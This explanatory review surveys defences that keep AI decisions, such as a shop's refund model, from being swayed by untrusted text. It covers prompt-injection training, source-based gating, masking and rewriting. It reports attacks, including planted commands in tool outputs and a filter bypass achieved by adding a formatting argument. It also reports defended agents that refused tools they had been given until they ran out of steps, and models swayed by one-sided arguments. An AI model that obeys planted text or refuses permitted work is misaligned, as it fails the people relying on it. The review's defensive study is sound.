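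The researchers tested the effect of trigger words with 113 harmless prompts containing words that are common in attacks, such as "override". Llama-3 refused 7.1% of them without a defence, 12.4% with StruQ and 15.9% with SecAlign. On Mistral, StruQ raised refusals from 2.7% to 15.0%, while SecAlign lowered them to zero. The paper emphasises much larger increases, of 40 to 50 points, between ordinary harmless prompts and those with trigger words, but these occurred with two separate filters that screen text before it reaches the model. ProtectAIv2 blocked 13.8% of the ordinary prompts and 53.9% of those with trigger words, and LakeraGuard blocked 9.1% and 58.5% respectively.

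The trigger words explain only part of that increase. When the researchers removed them, ProtectAIv2 still blocked 23.8% of the prompts and LakeraGuard 47.7%. The words therefore account for about 30 percentage points on ProtectAIv2 and 11 on LakeraGuard, and something else about these prompts must account for the rest.

### Agents that don't finish their tasks

Li and Zhao, two of the same researchers, then tested StruQ and SecAlign on agents in *The Autonomy Tax* (2026). They gave each model 97 tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday jobs such as finding a file or booking a hotel, with at most ten steps per task. They added attack-like phrases to about 30% of the tool outputs, but each model took its first step before seeing any of those outputs.

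The last column of the table divides all the steps an agent took by the number of tasks it finished.

| Model | Defence | Valid first action | Tasks finished | Steps per finished task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None | 96.9% | 86.6% | 6 |
| Llama-3-8B | StruQ | 22.7% | 80.4% | 7 |
| Llama-3-8B | SecAlign | 52.6% | 63.9% | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Meta SecAlign | 94.8% | 85.6% | 6 |
| Mistral-7B | None | 97.9% | 50.5% | 12 |
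| Mistral-7B | StruQ | 23.7% | 14.4% | 60 |
| Mistral-7B | SecAlign | 53.6% | 1.0% | 964 |

The March paper summarises these results as a fall in task completion from 50.5–86.6% to 1.0–80.4%, which combines very different cases. At the low end, Mistral with SecAlign finished one task out of 97. At the high end, Llama-3 with StruQ lost only 6 percentage points. Meta SecAlign, a version released by Meta, completed 85.6%, above the defended range. It seems to reduce completion very little, although the only undefended agent available for comparison is the older Llama-3-8B.

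With SecAlign, agents often said they couldn't use tools that the prompt had just given them. With StruQ, they mostly produced actions that the software couldn't read. The software treated both as temporary errors and asked again, so an agent could repeat the same refusal until it ran out of steps. Llama-3 with StruQ usually recovered, but two of its recorded results are hard to reconcile. It finished 41.2% of its tasks within two steps, according to the record, but gave a valid first action in only 22.7%.

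SecAlign's training may explain part of the damage. In the researchers' example of a preferred reply, the model points out a command in a file and declines to follow it, but doesn't do the task. Training on 30,000 such comparisons could easily teach a model to refuse in general.

Many attacks also got past the defences. Llama-3 refused 82.7% of 289 attack prompts without a defence, 37.4% with StruQ and 26.7% with SecAlign. These rates don't apply to attacks in general, because Li and Zhao chose 160 prompts that had beaten a defended model but not an undefended one, and 129 that had beaten several defences. They also count only refusals as successes, so an agent that ignores a planted command and carries on with its task, which is what these defences are for, would count as a failure.

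A test with 500 attack prompts and 500 harmless ones avoids that selection. Meta SecAlign refused 68.0% of the attacks, compared with 79.6% for the undefended model. When the software labelled the attack text as untrusted, Meta SecAlign also refused 79.6% of the attacks, but its refusal rate on harmless prompts rose from 0.2% to 3.6%.

### Which costs carry over to one-sided argument?

None of these defences targets a customer who argues that thirty days means working days. He gives no command, asks for nothing dangerous and writes ordinary English. Their rates therefore can't be used to predict how many needless refusals, errors or unfinished tasks a warning or balanced context would cause for the shop.

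The increase in queries carries over most directly, because it doesn't depend on what the attack says. Running a refund request with the two sides in both orders doubles the number of queries, and so does running it with and without the customer's comment. Doing both takes four queries if each version has two orders. For a typed model, the number of queries matters more than the length of the answers.

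A model trained to resist persuasion could also plausibly learn to distrust the wrong signals, such as emotional words or any text after the order record. It might then ignore a furious customer whose kettle did leak. Resist-only training in DuET-PD made a model reject nearly all valid corrections, but that doesn't show that particular words or positions were responsible. A direct test would write the same valid correction in calm and angry language and place each version before and after the record.

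It is less certain that these defences harm tool use. Asking an agent to weigh both sides changes its behaviour much less than retraining does, and a typed model has no tools to misuse and can't return an unreadable action. Training a chat agent to resist one-sided arguments could have side effects like those of SecAlign, but the persuasion studies measured answers to questions, not task completion.

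### Scoring balance together with refusals

A model that refuses to discuss either side of an issue treats both sides equally, so a test of balance also has to count refusals. In November 2025, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published a test of political even-handedness that counts them. It covers six models and uses thousands of prompts on hundreds of stances.

The prompts come in pairs that approach the same topic from opposite sides. One pair described in eWeek's *Anthropic* asks the model to argue that the Affordable Care Act strengthens healthcare, and then that it weakens it. An AI grader gives three scores:

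- Even-handedness compares the detail and engagement of the two responses. Three full paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly.
- Opposing perspectives measures whether a response acknowledges counterarguments.
- Refusals measures whether the model takes on the request at all.

Fortune (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% on Anthropic's test of even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. It also reports low refusal rates for Claude. Anthropic had trained Claude for even-handedness, so its test may favour the qualities it trained for.

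Shen, Appel and colleagues (2025) checked the grader in *Political Even-handedness Evaluation V1* by comparing ratings from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The correlations were 0.86 for even-handedness, 0.82 for refusals and 0.76 for opposing views. The two graders mostly agree, but they could share biases. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) quotes Anthropic's caveat that political bias has no agreed definition or measure. It also mentions that GPT-5 showed less political bias than OpenAI's earlier models in a separate test by OpenAI.

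A shop that has a model write the missing side of each refund request could use paired prompts to test it. The shop would ask for the best argument for approval and the best argument for refusal, then check whether the model argues one of them badly or declines to write it. But every prompt in this test openly asks for one side, so a model that argues equally well for both could still be easy to sway when it has to choose.

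### How a composite score hides a trade-off

Some studies combine several measures into one score, which can give very different defences similar results. *ProMoral-Bench* compares ten ways of prompting GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1. Its overall score combines accuracy on moral questions, the share of harmful requests that the model obeys and the share of harmless requests that it refuses.

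Two of the ten prompts have almost the same composite score. One gives only the task, and the other tells the model to reason from stated values. The table shows each prompt's rates, averaged over the four models, and how they combine into the composite score.

| | Plain prompt | Value-based prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests obeyed | 50.5% | 25.5% |
| Harmless requests refused | 8.6% | 17.6% |
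| Scaled score, harmful requests | 0.02 | 0.73 |
| Scaled score, harmless requests | 0.69 | 0.06 |
| Safety score (average of the two) | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Scaled score, moral questions | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| Composite | 0.504 | 0.502 |

The value-based prompt halves the harmful requests that models obey and doubles the harmless ones they refuse. The change is much larger on DeepSeek, where obeyed harmful requests fall from 69% to 11% and refused harmless requests rise from 1% to 31%. The composite score shows a tie, even though a shop assistant and a laboratory that handles dangerous materials would make opposite choices about using the prompt.

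The scaled safety scores place each rate between the worst and best averages among the ten prompts:

scaled score = (worst − rate) / (worst − best)

The average share of harmful requests obeyed ranges from 15.9% to 51.3%, and the average share of harmless requests refused ranges from 4.2% to 18.5%. The spans are 35.4 points and, before rounding, about 14.4 points. Dividing by these spans makes each point of over-refusal count about 2.5 times as much as a point of obeyed harmful requests. That weight depends only on which prompts were in the study, so adding an eleventh prompt that led to refusals of half of all harmless requests would change it. The composite is 2MS / (M + S), the harmonic mean of the safety score, S, and the score for moral questions, M.

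Thomas and colleagues publish the separate rates and warn that the composite only ranks prompts within their study. When the model was given a role, the average refusal rate for harmless requests rose from 8.6% to 11.7%, and on DeepSeek it rose from 1% to 9%. They describe the role as a safety gain with no measurable downside because the change in these refusals was not statistically significant, but the test doesn't rule out an increase large enough for a shop to notice.

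The composite score does not include the amount of computation used, which the paper reports separately. Giving the model a role used an average of 572 tokens per example. A prompt that took the model through several imagined scenarios used 12,487, nearly 22 times as many, and its composite score was far lower.

### The minimum a defence study should report

A shop choosing a defence against one-sided comments would need at least these results, for each model and with the number of cases behind every rate:

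- Wrong approvals and wrong refusals, counted separately, from the kind of test that detects over-correction. It should also include comments written to beat the defence.
- The share of valid corrections that the model accepts, with and without the defence.
- Refusals of harmless requests, both ordinary ones and ones that resemble an attack. Evasive and unreadable answers need their own counts, and people should check a sample of the labels.
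- Clean accuracy for each kind of task, including cases in which the outside text is useful.
- For agents, the share of tasks finished without an attack, and how many failures happen at the first step.
- Queries, tokens and time for each finished task, along with the share of cases that the system passes to a person, since staff time is also a cost.

The study should also explain how the researchers chose the test cases. If it gives a composite score, it should report the separate rates alongside it, so that a shop that would rather pay one bad refund than lose an honest customer can apply its own weights.

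## Can the decision be shielded from untrusted text altogether?

The decision can be shielded if the software knows who wrote each piece of text and the decision doesn't depend on information from outsiders. The shop can decide a refund from its order record, its policy and the repair desk's notes, and leave the customer's comment out of the query used to decide. Wang and colleagues built a defence on this idea, the Provenance Gate, and proved that no comment can change its output. The drawback is that an honest customer can't directly change the output either.

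### How the gate works

The gate sorts everything added to a case by its source. Authorised entries come from sources that may supply or change facts, such as the repair desk. Unauthorised entries come from everyone else, including the customer. Each decision then takes four steps:

1. The model decides from the record and all the entries, as it would without the gate.
2. The model decides again from the record and the authorised entries only. This is the trusted decision.
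3. The gate returns the trusted decision.
4. If the two decisions differ, the gate reports the difference and holds back the change, because only the unauthorised entries can have caused it.

Suppose the customer's argument about working days persuades the model to approve the late refund in step 1. The result of step 2 is still a refusal, so the shop refuses the refund, and its staff learn that the comment would have changed the answer. If the repair desk has confirmed a leak, the refund is approved in step 2, whatever the customer wrote.

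The software usually has a decision from before anyone added an entry. When there are no authorised entries, that decision is also the trusted one, so the gate needs no extra query; otherwise it needs one.

Running step 2 only when the new decision differs from the earlier one would use less compute, but it would miss some errors. Suppose the repair desk confirms the leak, and the manufacturer, who would have to pay for the kettle, adds a comment blaming the customer. If the comment leads the model to refuse the refund, the decision is the same as before the entries arrived, so step 2 wouldn't run. Only the second query shows that the decision should have changed to an approval.

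An authorised source might also reinterpret the policy instead of reporting a fact. A repair technician, for example, should be able to report a leak but not to redefine "days". The second query therefore includes a rule probe, a question about whether any entry changes or reinterprets the rule for the decision. If authorised entries have changed the decision, the gate accepts the change only when the model gives "no" a probability of at least 0.5. Otherwise it sends the case to a person.

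The gate also sends a case to a person when the trusted answer falls exactly on the boundary between two decisions. This happened with a sarcastic review that called a film "best enjoyed by frat boys". Jev rates reviews from 0 to 4, and the right rating was 1, for negative. Without comments, Jev gave the review 0.50. Two comments that read the phrase as praise raised the score to 2.01, which counts as neutral. The gate left out the comments and got 0.50 again, halfway between levels 0 and 1, so it passed the review to a person, as it would have done if nobody had commented.

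### Why comments can't change the output

Changing the unauthorised entries can't change the gate's output. The output depends only on the model's decision on the record, its decision on the record with the authorised entries, and its answer to the rule probe on that same text, and the model produces all three without seeing any unauthorised entry. The decision from step 1 does depend on the unauthorised entries, but it only determines whether the gate reports a difference.

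Computer scientists call this property noninterference. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) proves a version of it for programs that call language models, in which a result can depend only on inputs with the same or a lower security label. An established way to achieve noninterference is to run a program once for each security level, and *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026) notes that others have proposed this for language models. The gate's second query is a simple case of the same idea.

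The proof assumes that the software labels every source correctly and that the model always gives the same answer to the same input. Jev comes close to meeting the second assumption. Wang and colleagues found that repeating a query changed 1.4% of Jev's correct decisions. In *JevAdvBench*, a benchmark of attacks on typed decision models, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) counted only 4 wrong answers in 2,388 repeated calls (0.17%), although they included only questions that Jev had already answered correctly twice.

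This randomness shouldn't help an attacker much, because his comment isn't in the second query and can't make any answer more likely. But it can cause false reports of a difference. And if each new comment triggered a new second query, a customer could keep writing until he got the answer he wanted by chance. The shop can prevent this by keeping the trusted decision until the record or an authorised entry changes.

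The proof doesn't cover what happens after a report. If a staff member reads the comment before reviewing the case, the comment may persuade them instead. Someone could also trigger many reports to overload the staff.

### What the tests add to the proof

The gate blocked all 75 replayed attacks on Jev and all 225 on the five other models. On Jev it held back 74 changes and sent the film review to a person. These results follow almost directly from the design. Wang and colleagues had attacked only decisions that were correct before the comments arrived, and the gate returned those earlier decisions because the test cases had no authorised entries. They did not rerun the attack against the gate because the proof shows it could not succeed.

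The gate works equally well against commands. These may be more dangerous to Jev than the 1.8% success rate measured by Wu and Lim suggests. Hu and colleagues found that commands to return a particular wrong answer flipped 92.0% of Jev's correct decisions, while flawed arguments without a command flipped 77.2%.

Part of the gap probably comes from how much effort went into the attacks. Wu and Lim mostly reused fixed texts, and their adaptive attacker could only combine ready-made phrases. Hu and colleagues had a language model write new attacks, with up to 96 queries per question. But even a single attempt to plant a command succeeded about a quarter of the time, so the different questions must matter too. Wu and Lim tested only an agent's choice of its next action, while Hu and colleagues covered 71 scenarios, from customer support to content moderation. Hu and colleagues also relied on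 language models, not people, to check that most edits left the right answer unchanged.

It is less clear whether the gate lets legitimate changes through. Wang and colleagues tested this on 18 records for which a program could compute the right answer. Each record had one authorised change of fact, and across all the records there were 42 unauthorised entries that asserted a fact, reframed the criterion or stated a conclusion. With the gate in place, none of the unauthorised entries changed any model's decision.

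| Model | Final accuracy with the gate | Authorised changes held or sent to a person | Unauthorised entries followed without the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 96.7% | 0% | 11.9% |
| kev-9B | 75.0% | 0% | 0% |
| kev-4B | 80.0% | 0% | 7.1% |
| kev-0.8B | 70.3% | 45.5% | 46.2% |
| strands | 77.4% | 6.2% | 21.6% |
| laya | 95.7% | 0% | 56.2% |

On kev-0.8B, the smallest version of kev, the rule probe wrongly flagged 45.5% of the authorised changes as changes to the rule. Each model had at most 18 such changes, so this must be 5 out of 11. The probe wrongly flagged none on jev, but that result is also uncertain, because even 0 out of 18 is compatible with a true rate of about 15%.

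These records also had clear rules, which made it easy to separate fact from interpretation. A real note from the repair desk might say that the customer couldn't have noticed the leak until he unpacked the kettle in April, so the deadline should run from then. This mixes a fact with a new reading of the policy, and nobody has tested how the probe handles such notes.

### Two defences that keep the comments

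Two other defences in the same study let the model read the comments. A confidence gate sends uncertain answers to a person, and a probe filter discards comments that seem to change the rule. Under an adaptive attack, 13 of 60 decisions still flipped with the confidence gate and 8 with the probe filter. Even when there were no comments, and so no attack, the confidence gate needlessly sent 56 of Jev's 216 correct decisions (26%) to a person.

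The probe filter and the Provenance Gate apply the same question to different text. In the filter, the model answers it about the attacker's comments, so the attacker can rewrite them until the answer is no. In the Provenance Gate, the model answers it only about text from authorised sources, which the attacker can't write.

The confidence gate's cost depends on how software calculates confidence. For a choice among n options, Jev reports

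confidence = (n × p_max − 1) / (n − 1)

where p_max is the probability of the most likely option. This is 0 when all the options are equally likely and 1 when the model is certain. With two options, such as approve and refuse, a threshold of 0.8 requires a probability of 0.9. Many correct decisions fall below that, so the shop's staff would have to review them even if no customer ever tried to manipulate the model.

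Attackers can also cause a model to make confident mistakes. Hu and colleagues tested a confidence threshold of 0.8 on questions that Jev had answered correctly and confidently before the attack. Under attack, 58.7% of the answers still passed, and 23.5% of those were wrong, so 13.8% of the attacked requests ended in a wrong automatic decision. When the attack was a flawed argument, 81.6% of the answers that passed were wrong. Raising the threshold to 0.99 reduced the error rate among passing answers to 7.9%, but only 37.7% of the answers then passed.

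In *Same Attack, Different Judge*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) found confidence more useful for catching errors. Jev had flagged 79 of 100 harmful requests. When a sentence was added that asked only why someone might make such a request, Jev let 7 of the 79 through, all with low confidence, so a threshold would have sent them to a person. The study used one fixed sentence on a task with a clear list of hazards, whereas Hu and colleagues used the model's own probabilities to refine each attack. Hu and colleagues also stopped searching once an answer was wrong by a margin of 0.1, so an attacker who aimed for high confidence might do even better.

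### What can still go wrong with the Provenance Gate

The gate can't protect a decision from outside text that reaches the model as part of the record. The unlabelled sentences in the *JevOut* attack would get past it, and so would a customer's email that an employee pastes into the order notes. The software therefore has to label text when it first arrives and keep the label when someone copies it.

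An authorised source can also be dishonest. If a customer bribes a technician to report a nonexistent leak, the gate accepts the report because it looks like an ordinary fact from the repair desk. The rule probe wouldn't help, since it checks for changes to the rule, not false facts.

The gate also does not correct the model's own mistakes. Without comments, Jev answered 220 of the 300 test questions correctly, and the gate would return most of the other 80 answers unchanged. In the test with 18 records, kev-9B followed none of the unauthorised entries, and the gate blocked none of its authorised changes. The model's final accuracy was still only 75%, so the errors were presumably its own.

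Sometimes the model has to judge the untrusted text itself. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) gives the examples of reviewing a paper and ranking products. The decision should then depend only on the text's relevant content, but the software can't ensure this by removing the text.

Hu and colleagues demonstrated the problem on Agentgateway, software that screens messages before they reach a chat model. Its official Jev filter scores each message for trying to break the model's rules and rejects those that score 2 or more. One message that tried to break the rules scored 2.5. Adding an argument that it only asked for a certain answer format lowered its score to 1.8, and the filter let it through in all three trials. The Provenance Gate couldn't help here, because the filter would have nothing to score without the user's message.

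### When the outsider is right

If a customer correctly points out that the model miscounted the days, the gate will issue a report but still return the wrong refusal. In the earlier example of 1,000 refund requests with no defence, misleading comments overturned 40 right decisions and valid corrections fixed 90 wrong ones, for a final accuracy of 85%. If the shop installs the gate and ignores its reports, the 40 right decisions stand, but so do the 90 wrong ones, and accuracy falls to 80%.

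If staff review all 130 reports and always decide correctly, accuracy rises to 89%, because the shop keeps the 40 and also gets the 90 corrections. So the outside text is still useful when it can't change the decision, because it helps staff find cases to check. Some errors still go unreported. In the example, the model ignores 10 valid corrections, so the two decisions match in those cases and staff get no report.

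Wang and colleagues haven't tested how often such reviewers make the right decision, or how many reports a real shop would receive.

Sorting text by source avoids a problem with changing the model itself. Shapira and colleagues disrupted an internal mechanism that makes models defer to users. This left most other abilities intact but also weakened the effect of corrections from reliable sources. The gate doesn't change the model, so a correction from the repair desk keeps its full effect.

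Software agents depend on outside information even more than refund decisions do. *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to send money to Alice without giving her account number. The agent has to get the number from a banking tool, so the tool's output must influence the transfer, but it should not be allowed to change who receives the money. A gate that sorts sources into only two kinds can't make this distinction, because it must either remove the tool's output, which prevents the transfer, or authorise it, which could also allow it to change the recipient.

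*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) weakens outside text instead of removing it. Before an agent uses a tool, the system reruns the step with versions of the outside text that keep the information but tone down anything that could direct the agent. If the agent no longer proposes roughly the same action, the system blocks the original action. In tests on four models, no fixed attack succeeded, and the defence used about twice the usual number of tokens. Adaptive attacks succeeded 6.6% of the time on Gemini 2.5, compared with 29.5% to 82.0% for the other defences in that test. The paper offers no proof of security, and it excludes attacks that only change what a model writes, for example by biasing a review.

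Ahad and colleagues then tested AttriGuard on 24 matched cases that differed only in whether the user had authorised the action. It blocked 47.1% of the authorised actions and 36.3% of the unauthorised ones, a difference that chance could explain. In a live test with 14 other tasks, however, it reduced unauthorised outcomes from 24.3% to 2.9% when outside text conflicted with the user's request. Both results are compatible with a defence that stops many attacks but can't tell legitimate use of outside information from manipulation. A shop that reruns decisions without the customer's comment faces the same difficulty, because a changed decision shows only that the comment had an effect, not whether that effect was legitimate.

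### Letting part of the text through

Several systems rewrite outside text before the model reads it. In *CausalArmor* (2026), a language model removes instructions from a tool's output and keeps only facts relevant to the user's request. *VIGIL* (2026) reduces tool descriptions to objective facts and deletes anything that might not be factual. SONAR, the method in *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026), removes whole sentences that contain planted instructions and leaves the rest in their original order.

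These systems target commands, so SONAR might leave a customer's argument about working days untouched. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a method closer to the refund problem, in which a model rewrites a conversation to remove the user's stated opinion, emotional language and other pressure while preserving the facts. A fresh copy of the answering model then responds to the rewritten version, and comparing its answer with the original one exposes sycophancy. A shop could rewrite conversations this way before each decision instead of only for comparison.

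Rewriting keeps more useful information than the gate does, but it lacks the gate's guarantee. The rewriting model reads the customer's text, so a customer might word an argument to look like a fact. The model could also delete too much and remove a valid correction. Even perfect rewriting would keep a false report of a leak, because the report is a factual claim.

*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) describes software that restricts outside text more tightly. It hides user comments, reviews and other untrusted parts of a web page from the agent and shows labelled placeholders instead. If the agent needs something from a hidden part, it sends a question to a separate model that can read that part. That model can return only a yes or no, a number, a date or an option from a list, so a planted command can't reach the agent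 as text.

On ten purpose-built websites with ten tasks each, agents completed about as many tasks with the defence as without it, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost. In a separate test, none of the planted commands succeeded. As with the Provenance Gate, the guarantee requires correct labels. On three real sites that the researchers labelled by hand, 15 to 30 rules per site marked all the untrusted parts.

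The guarantee covers which instructions the agent follows, but not whether the answers it receives are true. The separate model still reads the hostile text, which might cause it to answer yes when the correct answer is no. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes a similar weakness in a related system, where untrusted data can't add steps to an agent's plan but can influence which branch the agent follows. Full noninterference would prevent that influence.

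A shop may want to allow that limited influence. One model could read the customer's message and answer only whether he reports a fault on arrival. A yes would send the kettle to the repair desk, but it couldn't approve the refund. The argument about working days would have no effect because the model isn't asked about it, and a false report of a leak would lead to an unnecessary inspection. The shop would have to anticipate other useful corrections, for example by also asking the model whether the customer disputes a date in the record.
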